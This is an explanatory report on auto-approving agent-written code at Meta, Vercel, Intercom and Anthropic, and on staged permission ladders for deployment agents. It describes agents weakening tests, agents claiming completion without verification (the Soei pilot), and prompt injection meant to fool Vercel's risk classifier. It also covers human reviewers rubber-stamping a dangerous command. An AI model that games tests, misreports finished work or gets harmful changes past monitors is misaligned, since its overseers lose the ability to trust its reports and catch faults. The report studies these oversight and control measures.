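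## Letting low-risk changes through without a human reviewer

The online shop could list what its agent may release on its own, because text, images and styles make up most of its deployments. Companies with thousands of engineers make too many kinds of change for a short list. Several have built systems that estimate the risk of each change and let the lowest-risk changes skip human review.

Some of these systems can only approve a change, while others can also merge it. Neither permission includes deployment, but if a pipeline deploys every merge automatically, the approval may be the last decision before the change reaches customers.

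### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its engineers could no longer review code as fast as agents produced it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. The changes that people merged also had about twice as many lines, which implies roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

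A change goes through six steps:

1. **Classification by source.** RADAR first establishes whether a person or an automated tool made the change. Some tools follow fixed rules, for example to reorganise the list of libraries at the top of each file. Meta vets such a tool once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. When a language model wrote the change, RADAR examines each one separately.
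2. **Fixed exclusions.** RADAR won't approve changes to open-source code, to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the American law on financial reporting), or to code that needs additional reviews. An automated source also needs Meta's approval before RADAR will consider its changes.
3. **A learned risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR compares the score with a threshold. At the 20th percentile, only the safest 20% of changes qualify.
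4. **Review by a language model.** The model reads the change and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a bug or an exposed secret. It accepts the change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Automated validation.** The change has to pass checks based on fixed rules.
6. **A delay before landing.** Meta calls merging "landing". An approved automated change waits for a set time, and a person can still reject it during the wait.

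A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. Meta still uses canary releases and other staged rollouts to deploy changes after they land.

Many of the automated changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, which landed about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. RACER works from runbooks, each a prewritten prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. RADAR assesses each runbook separately.

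| Rule | What it means for a runbook |
|---|---|
| 60-day record | No production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough landed changes to judge |
| Daily cap | Between 10 and 2,000 changes, with the highest limits for runbooks that have a good safety record |
| Risk threshold | The safest 20% of changes qualify by default, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on a list of trusted ones |
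| Denylist | A permanent block if the runbook has caused incidents or targets sensitive areas |

RADAR blocks a runbook with a history of reverts, even if it allows another runbook that makes identical changes. It also blocks runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised. That rule is crude, because a runbook with a different name could edit the same files. The highest cap is also generous. If a model upgrade made a trusted runbook worse, the runbook could land up to 2,000 faulty changes in a day unless another step stopped them.

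Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the language model. It therefore loses much of the protection of checking each change with two different methods.

The rules for people's own changes are stricter on risk. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and the author must belong to an on-call rotation. RADAR may let the author land the change immediately and have a colleague review it later, or waive the review if the change meets further criteria. Engineers can submit code that an AI helped write, so some agent-written code probably takes this route too.

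### Why RADAR's changes fail less often

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. On its busiest days it reviewed 25,000. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Meta published these ratios but not the underlying rates.

The ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. RADAR selects the safest changes and leaves the dangerous ones to people, so its changes would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

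The risk score alone could produce a large gap. In an example from Adams and colleagues, it flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes include the remaining 40%, so an unflagged change is 13.5 times less likely to cause an incident (40/90 = 0.44, compared with 60/10 = 6), before any effect of the review method. RADAR usually sets a much stricter threshold, and its exclusions and language model remove more of the risky changes.

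The choice of denominator may also make RADAR's rates look too low. Adams and colleagues calculated both rates per change reviewed, but RADAR landed only 62% of those changes. If none of the remaining 38% reached the main code, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly a half and a thirtieth of the rates for other changes. Some of the 38% probably landed after a person reviewed them, so the true correction is likely smaller.

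Meta could compare RADAR with human review fairly by running a randomised trial. It would take the changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers and land the rest automatically. The two groups would be equally risky on average, so a clear difference in reverts or incidents would come from the method of review. If one change in 10,000 caused an incident, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 240,000 changes in each group, by the same rule of thumb that applies to canaries. At RADAR's busiest rate, about 15,000 changes a day would qualify, so Meta could finish in about a month, but few other companies have that many changes.

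Experts examined every incident, and a footnote in the paper appears to mean they judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But they made that judgement in hindsight, and it doesn't cover problems that never became incidents.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but their figures for reverts and incidents cover all 535,290 changes together. The newly admitted changes could be several times riskier than the older ones without changing the overall rates much. A separate rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would show whether they are.

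The gain in speed is easier to accept, although Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, and a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

### Vercel's classifier and trial

Vercel's system is simpler and has a closer comparison group. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a trial in the repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve every one.

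A classifier built on Google's Gemini model reads the title, description and code of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes that affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk. Styling, documentation, tests and feature flags that are switched off count as low risk. Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to files with a designated code owner always need human review.

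Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. **Silent classification.** The model labelled every pull request, but the labels changed nothing. The team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough.
2. **Visible labels.** The system posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link to report a mistake.
3. **Enforcement.** The system approved low-risk pull requests, which satisfied branch protection. High-risk ones still needed a person.

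Before starting, the team decided to end the trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if the mood among engineers was negative. Choosing the limits beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But 5.1% was a loose limit for low-risk changes, because engineers reverted only 0.39% of those that people had reviewed. They could have reverted unreviewed ones 13 times as often without exceeding the limit.

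Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. Comparing only low-risk changes removes much of the selection problem in Meta's figures, but some of it remains because engineers could still ask for a review, and may have done so when they were less sure of a change.

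The numbers are also small. Only two of the 1,184 changes were reverted, and both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time even if review had no effect. The absence of reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes is also weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

The 58% in the title is hard to reconcile with these figures. About 57% of low-risk changes skipped review and every high-risk change needed one, so fewer than 57% of all pull requests should have skipped it. The 58% may come from a later period or count only low-risk changes. Phamous and colleagues also write that an agent "reviews and merges" these pull requests, but the classifier can trigger only an approval or a warning comment. They describe engineers merging the pull requests themselves, often in the evening now that they don't have to wait for a reviewer.

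One rollback during the trial followed an incident. The change that was rolled back affected how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled it high risk, but a person reviewed it, wrongly approved it and merged it. This one case can't show that reviewing high-risk changes is useless, because the faults that reviewers stop don't become incidents.

Human review of high-risk changes appears to have improved. Reviewers handled about five pull requests a week instead of 13, and they first looked at large high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7. They raised security concerns about 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. They may have raised more concerns because they had more time, but also because they saw the labels and knew to look for danger. But the share of high-risk changes that people barely looked at before approving stayed at about 12%.

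### When the classifier finds no sign of danger

Vercel's classifier has to quote lines from the code before it labels a change, which makes it harder for a reassuring title to skew the label. If it finds no evidence of risk in those lines, it labels the change "low". Yet Phamous and colleagues say they tuned it to prefer false alarms, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a dangerous change nobody reads.

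These two choices conflict when the danger isn't visible in the changed lines. Suppose the online shop's agent adds a page that shows a past order and forgets to check who is asking for it. The fault is a missing line, so the classifier may find nothing to quote. RADAR's language model has the opposite default and must find grounds for calling a change safe. That sends more harmless changes to human reviewers, but they also see the kinds of change the model doesn't recognise.

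The classifier labelled 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of those affecting security as high risk. If a team made 20 such changes a week, it would label one or two as low risk, though the rule on code owners would catch some of them. Treating changes to tests as low risk is also risky, because an agent might weaken a test that its next change would otherwise fail.

An attacker can try to manipulate the label with text in the pull request. Vercel gives the classifier no tools and lets it answer only "high" or "low". The system removes invisible characters that could hide instructions and never automatically approves a change from a first-time contributor. Each time Vercel deploys the system, it runs three simulated attacks and requires all of them to fail. If the model returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person. Vercel calls this "fail-open", though security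 engineers would usually call it failing closed, because the merge stays blocked.

Phamous and colleagues write that the worst an attack could do is get one low-risk pull request approved. That understates the danger, because an attacker would want a harmful change labelled low risk. The change would also have to come from a trusted author, but an agent working under a trusted engineer's account would meet that requirement even if it had read planted instructions.

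### What Intercom and Anthropic leave to people

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has gone further towards automatic deployment. According to its *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and AI approves more than 19% with no human reviewer. Merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so approving a change there is almost the same as permitting its deployment. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes written by Claude reached production without human approval.

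Several agents each check one aspect of a change, such as its safety or whether the code matches the description. In a test on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless. The engineers assumed this was an error, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

The system won't approve a large change, so the author has to split it up. Small changes are easier to check and roll back, but splitting can also hide a risk. One pull request might loosen a permission and the next might add a page that relies on the old, stricter permission, and each could look safe by itself. Any engineer can ask for a human review, and the person who ships a change must watch it in production. Intercom doesn't name any kind of code that always needs human review.

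Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, so they don't show the effect of skipping human review. When agents write nearly everything, the few changes that people still write may be the hardest. The company also says that downtime from faulty code fell by 35% while deployments doubled, but it was changing much else about its engineering during those months.

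Anthropic sorts its own codebases by risk. Clinton writes that a person must approve every change in some of them, and that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. For other code, Claude can review and merge changes, and people check a sample of the approvals, weighted towards riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, where a person must approve each of its comments. Staff also try to get malicious changes past it.

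The Claude Code team reports that its merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges doubled and the share fell by 40%, the number of reverts would still rise by 20%. There was no comparison group, so better models or different work could explain part of the fall in the revert rate.

Every AI reviewer in that team's process is Claude. Paddo (2026), a developer who blogs about AI coding, objects to this in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. In paddo's work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. These results come from one developer's logs, and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. Still, they count against Clinton's claim that narrowly focused review agents don't share blind spots, at least when the same model runs all of them.

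Anthropic's products for customers have also moved toward approval without a human reviewer. When Anthropic launched an AI reviewer in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving a pull request was "still a human call". Eight months later, in *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), it announced a product that can approve them. A team writes its approval policy in a file in the repository, and Claude can approve the changes that the policy allows. This file needs a human owner, as a code-owners file does. Anthropic designed a companion agent to repair failed checks and merge conflicts, but not to approve or merge changes.

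| Company | What its system can do | What it leaves to people | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Approve and merge | Open-source and financial-reporting code, and changes that fail a risk check | Invests heavily in AI; its own staff evaluated RADAR |
| Vercel | Approve | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure | Sells AI development services, including the gateway its classifier uses |
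| Intercom | Approve changes that deploy within minutes of merging | Any change that an engineer wants a person to review | Sells AI customer service and gains from a reputation for using AI well |
| Anthropic | Approve and merge in lower-risk code | Regulated and critical code, including entire codebases | Sells Claude and Claude Ship |

Smaller adopters have set similar limits. Customer.io, which sells software for sending marketing messages, leaves architectural, infrastructure and breaking changes to people. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports more than 500 AI approvals over three months with no production incidents. The system assesses a change's complexity before its tests, because tests give more confidence in a complex change but don't make it simple.

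PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, planned its own version of RADAR in a May 2026 playbook. The playbook (PyTorch, 2026) limits automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files, because the method depends on trusting the author. At the time, PyTorch's main repository did not accept AI-generated code that nobody had reviewed. By November, the new system, GreenLight, was approving maintainers' pull requests (InfoQ, *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*, 2026).

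### The case for skipping review

The best argument for these systems is that mandatory review often takes people's time without improving the code. At Vercel, people approved over half of pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues call this "theater". They distinguish agreeing on what to build from verifying that it works, and argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification, which AI does well.

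Anthropic's human reviewers usually skim changes for obvious problems and poor design, and assume that the AI reviewers have checked whether the code works. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, described this practice in an interview that O'Reilly published.

The amount of code makes careful review even harder. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. A pull request can take much longer to review than its prompt took to write.

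An approval without comments doesn't prove that the reviewer added nothing, though. A sound change may need no comment. Authors may also work more carefully when they expect a colleague to read the result, and a short trial could end before their habits changed.

The argument about attention is more convincing. A reviewer with five hours a week can spend about 23 minutes on each of 13 pull requests. If eight of those are documentation and styling changes that no longer need review, the reviewer can spend an hour on each of the other five, such as changes to payments and access rules. This works only if the company keeps those hours free for review and doesn't fill them with more changes.

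### What a team may lose

Reviewing changes also teaches people about the system. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) writes that teams used to learn how their software fitted together by reading each other's changes. This took no planning because code was faster to read than to write, which is no longer true. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of its codebase.

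This matters most during an outage, when an engineer has to repair code that no colleague has read. Wu said that Anthropic still expects engineers to understand every line their agents write, partly so they can respond quickly to incidents. But the engineer responsible for the change may be asleep or have left the company.

Adams and colleagues reply that little knowledge is currently lost, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. That is plausible for jobs such as deleting unused code. They accept that this may change as RADAR covers more. Teams can also keep optional reviews for learning. At Vercel, people chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, though 70% of those changes received no comments. PyTorch plans a waiting period for changes to an owner's part of the code, so that someone who understands that whole part has a chance to look at them.

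The code can also get worse gradually, without any single change being bad enough to revert. If the shop's agent writes a new function for formatting prices every week because it doesn't find the old one, each may work, but after a year there will be about 50. When the rules for displaying tax change, somebody has to find and correct them all. Lamb still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or patches a symptom and leaves the cause. Most of this wouldn't show up in a revert rate, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture long-term maintainability.

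Human review doesn't reliably prevent this decline either. *More Code, Less Reuse* found that reviewers felt better about agents' changes even though these added more redundancy. To see whether quality is slipping, a team can have people read a random sample of automatically approved changes and track duplicated code alongside reverts. The trials at Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io were too short to show what happens over several years.

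Without a human reviewer, misclassified changes can do harm sooner. Even the shop's short list of safe changes carries some risk. Suppose its agent reads an outdated document and changes a banner from "Free delivery over £50" to "Free delivery over £30". The change affects only text, so the agent is allowed to deploy it without review. The checkout still charges for delivery on a £40 order, no alarm goes off, and customers complain that the shop misled them.

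A fair argument for automatic approval is that people misjudge risk too, as the reviewer of Vercel's redirect change did. A team can also combine a fixed list with a model's judgement. The shop could keep its list and add a classifier that can only send changes to a person, for example when the text mentions prices, delivery or refunds. If the classifier failed or an attacker fooled it, the agent could still release only text, images and styles. At Vercel, by contrast, a fooled classifier can let a change skip a review it would otherwise have needed.

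## How to widen, narrow and withdraw the permission over time

The online shop's grant lets its agent release text, images and styles by itself for 90 days. Before the grant expires, the owner has to decide whether to renew, widen or narrow it. The agent's record over those 90 days helps, but it is much better evidence about common faults than about rare disasters.

### Five permissions, each with a way back

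A team can widen an agent's permission in five steps. The numbers below are illustrative and suit a shop with 40 deployments a week.

| Permission | Evidence for granting it | What withdraws it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Propose changes only | The sandbox holds no production credentials | The sandbox connects to a production system |
| Deploy to a test environment | The systems refuse every forbidden action that a tester tries | Any forbidden action succeeds |
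| Deploy to production after a person approves the change | 50 test deployments, including ten deliberately faulty ones that the pipeline caught and rolled back | The agent deploys a version nobody approved, or a weekly forbidden-action test fails |
| Deploy one class of reversible change alone | 300 approved deployments of that class without a failure | Two rollbacks in a row, eight failures in 300 deployments, or one change outside the class |
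| Deploy more classes alone | A separate record for each class | The same limits, counted for each class |

Only a person should be able to widen the permission, after a new permission review, but the system should narrow it automatically. Narrowing it by mistake takes some hours of an engineer's time, while widening it by mistake could do far more harm. If the agent gets past one of its limits, it should go back to proposing changes, because the team no longer knows what else those limits fail to stop. If it has only made too many ordinary mistakes, it can go back to deploying with approval.

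The same agent can have different permissions for different work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asks what level of autonomy each task deserves and "what verification makes that level defensible". The shop's agent might be allowed to release text changes without approval, need approval for scripts, and be blocked from deploying migrations.

While a person approves each change, the production record measures the agent and the reviewer together. If the agent proposes 300 text changes and the reviewer sends back six because they show the wrong price, the production record shows no failures even though the agent's failure rate is 2%. Before removing the reviewer, the team therefore has to count every fault the reviewer caught as a failure by the agent.

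One ordinary failure is a poor reason to demote an agent. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 deployments, so demoting after one failure would eventually catch almost every agent the shop considers acceptable. If the shop instead demoted at the eighth failure in 300 deployments, it would demote such an agent only about 1% of the time. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the chance of demotion would be about two in three. Because the count reacts slowly, the shop also needs the rule about two rollbacks in a row. Meta's RADAR similarly judges each runbook on its last 60 days.

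The team also needs people who can take the work back. If the shop's agent loses its permission, an engineer has to approve 25 more deployments a week, which takes over six hours. An owner who has already filled those hours with other work will be tempted to raise the limit instead of withdrawing the permission.

### How Soei's levels compare

In *Soei* (October 2026), Khan and K S, two Intel employees, describe a system that records what coding agents do and separates an agent's claim to have finished from evidence that the work was checked. They propose five levels of autonomy.

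| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code for a person to apply | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, with the rate of unchecked work reported to the person |
| L2 | Edit files and hand them back without approval of each step | Every claim of completion is either verified or flagged, and no credentials appear in stored records |
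| L3 | Run several sessions or agents that build on each other's work | A record of the exact file versions passed between sessions, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | A signed record of each change's origin, completion tested against known answers, a log that can be replayed, and automatic withdrawal |

None of the first four levels includes deploying to production. An agent moves from coordinating other agents at L3 to merging and deploying unattended at L4, with no level for deploying to a test environment or deploying after approval. A team could add those stages to its L4 policy, but the proposal doesn't define them. The proposal gives more detail than the five-step ladder about the evidence an agent should leave while it is still writing code.

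Two of its measures are especially useful. The unverified hand-back rate is the share of code-changing episodes that end without a check after the agent's last edit. An episode runs from one human prompt to the next. Claim precision is the share of tasks marked complete that had a check between the edits and the claim of completion.

Khan and K S tried these measures on 45 sessions that Khan had run with GitHub Copilot between April and October 2026. Their software labelled 25.1% of 893 code-editing episodes as unverified. After auditing the labels, they estimated the true rate at 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Claim precision was 42.2%, less than half of the 95% they propose for L3. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in the raw logs of 16 of the 45 sessions.

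The rate depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the software labelled 42.1% of episodes as unverified because it missed informal checks, such as importing the changed code to see whether it loaded. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the agent's checks. A team that used this rate to decide on promotion would have to keep the definition of a check fixed, or the agent could appear to improve when only the software had changed.

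The prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so an episode that ends with a failed test counts as verified. Khan and K S list this as a top priority to fix. They also write that decisions about autonomy need a classifier with at least 95% precision, but theirs reached 83.3% for episodes it labelled unverified.

All the sessions came from one developer and one product, and Khan and K S call the study a pilot. They did not use the levels to promote or demote any agent, so there is no evidence yet that agents that meet the L4 conditions cause fewer production failures. The measures are reasonable for a team to start collecting, but the thresholds are proposals.

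### How many clean deployments are enough

The figure of 300 deployments in the five-step ladder comes from a short calculation. Suppose every deployment has the same probability p of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that n deployments in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

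(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate after 300 clean deployments is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the agent would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

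| Failure rate to rule out | Clean deployments needed | Time at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 7.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 75 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 144 years |

The shop's agent makes only 25 of the 40 weekly deployments alone, so it needs 12 weeks to make 300 that way, which fits within the 90-day grant. By the renewal date, the owner can have reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% of text, image and style changes fail.

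Requiring a perfect record will often rule out a good agent. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, well under the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 deployments without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n deployments and about 6.3/n after two, so the shop could accept one failure in 470 deployments or two in 630. It has to choose one of these rules before the trial, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if the owner extends the trial until the figures look good.

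A clean record can therefore justify routine permissions. A failure rate below 1% may be good enough when the failure is a misplaced image that someone can revert within minutes. But a clean record can't rule out rare disasters, because the shop would need one lasting 144 years to show that its chance of losing customer data was below the illustrative 1 in 100,000.

A larger company can accumulate changes faster. Anthropic, which was merging more than 30,000 a day by September 2026, would reach 300,000 within ten days. But most of those changes would give an agent no reason or opportunity to delete a database, so completing them without a deletion would show little about what the agent does when it does have a reason or opportunity.

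### What Vercel's counts can establish

The same reasoning applies to Vercel's trial, in which engineers reverted none of 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of 513 that people had reviewed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.45% on the revert rate for unreviewed changes. Phamous and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook method when failures are rare. Its 95% range is zero to about 0.6%. The upper end is higher than 0.45% mainly because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions, while the rule of three only sets an upper limit.

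The Wilson interval for the reviewed changes runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%. The two intervals overlap widely, so review could have lowered the true revert rate, raised it or left it unchanged.

Chance could easily have put both reverts in the reviewed group. If review had no effect, each of the two reverts was equally likely to be any of the 1,184 changes. The probability that both were among the 513 is:

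513/1,184 × 512/1,183 ≈ 0.19

That is far too likely to suggest that skipping review made the code safer.

The trial supports the claim that the revert rate for unreviewed changes was below the 1% safety threshold Vercel had set, but not the stronger claim that skipping review makes no difference. By the rule of thumb for canaries, Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group to detect a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is roughly ten times as many as it had.

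### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three works only if deployments are independent. If the shop's agent updates the same banner on ten pages at once, a wrong price will appear on all ten or none. Three hundred such deployments amount to only 30 separate tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Similarly, a trial that ends in November, after a quiet season, shows little about how the agent's changes will perform in the December rush.

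The work may also be easier during the trial. Engineers who are unsure about a new agent tend to give it simple tasks, then harder ones once it has done well. Mixing classes of change in one record hides this shift. If a record of 300 clean deployments contains 290 text changes and ten script changes, the upper bound on the failure rate for scripts is about 26%, so the ladder requires a separate record for each class.

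The count also leaves out faults that nobody notices. If monitoring detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, so 300 clean deployments rule out only rates above 2%. The shop can estimate the share it detects by deploying known faults to the test environment and counting how many trigger an alarm. Some faults take weeks to appear, such as a wrong delivery charge that customers report after seeing it on their bank statements. The shop should therefore wait perhaps 30 days before counting a deployment as clean, and record a fault found late against the date the agent made the change.

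An agent's record applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and surrounding software, any of which may change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that sends 93% of requests to the right team on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the supplier updates the model without notice. A long clean record from the old model would only have delayed the discovery of this drop.

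### Changes that restart the trial

The team should decide in advance which changes cancel the record. The shop might use these rules:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| A different model, or a new version of the same one | The agent needs approval again and starts a full trial |
| A new tool or credential that can alter a live system | A new permission review, then a full trial |
| A new class of change | A trial for that class, while the others continue |
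| An edit to the agent's prompt or rules file | A set of repeated tests, with a full trial if the agent does worse or the result is unclear |
| A change to the required checks, canary or alarms | The team replays known faults, and restarts the count if the new set-up catches fewer |
| A new page or product that uses the same code | The record continues |

These rules limit how much any trial can establish. If the shop adopts a new model every three months, even an agent that handled all 40 weekly deployments would complete only 520 before its count returned to zero, so the best possible bound would be about 0.6%. Earlier models' records are still useful for planning, but the shop can't simply add them to the new model's count.

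The shop can continue automatic deployment during an upgrade by keeping the old model for live releases while the new one prepares the same changes in the background, much as Vercel's classifier at first labelled changes without affecting them. If the supplier offers fixed model versions, the shop can choose when to upgrade. Otherwise, it should run its tests every week in case the model has changed without notice.

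*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zup, a Brazilian software company, puts new tools, prompts and safety settings for its coding agent, CodeGen, through development and staging before they reach all users. This treats a change to the agent as seriously as a change to the company's other software. A prompt edit can affect everything the agent does afterwards, even though it may look like a change to documentation.

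### Testing a changed agent with AgentAssay

Before the shop restarts a trial with live changes, it can test the new agent on prepared tasks. One run of each task isn't enough, because the same agent may succeed the first time and fail the second. AgentAssay is a framework for running each task many times and deciding whether the results justify deployment.

The team sets a minimum pass rate, and the software calculates a 95% Wilson interval around the rate it observes. If the whole interval is at or above the minimum, the agent passes. If the whole interval is below it, the agent fails. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The deployment gate combines these results as follows:

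- **Deploy:** the agent passes every task, and the tasks exercise enough of its tools and behaviour.
- **Block:** the agent fails at least one task.
- **Manual:** no task fails, but at least one is inconclusive or the tests cover too little, so a person decides.

Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. It rises above 85% only after about 200 runs. An ordinary test that uses only the observed 90% would have passed the agent after 50 runs.

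To compare a new version of the agent with the old one, the team first sets the highest acceptable chance of wrongly concluding that the agent has got worse (alpha) and of missing a drop of a chosen size (beta). With alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each version, by Bhardwaj's formula. If the team instead compares the new version with a fixed target of 90%, about 100 runs are enough. With a sequential test, the team checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is clear, which takes about 52 runs on average if the agent has not changed.

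By itself, the comparison test blocks fewer bad versions than Bhardwaj's proof suggests. Bhardwaj argues that with enough runs, the test has at least a 90% chance of failing an agent whose pass rate has dropped by the chosen amount. But the agent fails only if the drop observed in the test is also at least that large. When the true drop is exactly the chosen amount, random variation puts the observed drop below it about half the time. Most of those cases come out as inconclusive and go to a person, so the chance of a false pass is still about 10%.

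Repeated runs are also expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 tasks 100 times each could cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. AgentAssay can reduce this cost by comparing patterns in the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes, as well as whether it succeeds. In one setting in Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes, while counting passes and failures detected none. Behaviour can change without getting worse, though, so somebody may have to investigate each change detected.

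Bhardwaj also recommends a limit of 30 runs per task in ordinary pipelines. Even if all 30 runs pass, the lower bound on the pass rate is only 89%. Under the threshold test, establishing a 99% pass rate would take 381 runs without a failure.

The experiments covered five models and three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and code generation) in 7,605 runs. None involved deploying software. For the shop, this kind of test is most useful for catching a clear deterioration before the new agent works on anything live. It can also include emergencies, such as a failed release at the busiest hour, that might never happen during a 12-week trial.

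### Earned permission and habit

At Zup, developers decide when to let the company's coding agent, CodeGen, act without approval. It starts in approval mode, where a person has to confirm every file edit and shell command. Pinto and colleagues observed that developers gradually switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. The researchers credit this with making developers willing to adopt the agent, and compare approval to scaffolding that people remove at their own pace.

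This is a sensible way to introduce a tool that works on a developer's own machine. But Pinto and colleagues don't report how many developers switched, how long they waited or how often something went wrong afterwards. They leave the transition as an open question, and ask whether a system could adjust supervision based on the difficulty of the task, the agent's past success and how easily someone could reverse the action.

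Developers may stop checking an agent's work because it has been reliable, or because they are tired of approving each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals can come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. A long list of approvals is therefore weak evidence for widening the agent's permission, and the team needs to know what happened after each one.

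Usage data shows the same shift on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic, which published the figures, interprets this as users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening at that point works for an edit someone can undo, but is too late for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

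More recent data suggests that many approvals involve little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment, however, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

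Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the classifier the default when it published the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose in an unfamiliar test environment than in their own code. These low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during a session, because they were the same throughout.

People's attention also depends on what they are deciding. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan gives them something to disagree with, so a team that wants a real decision from a reviewer should ask rarely and describe the whole change and its consequences.

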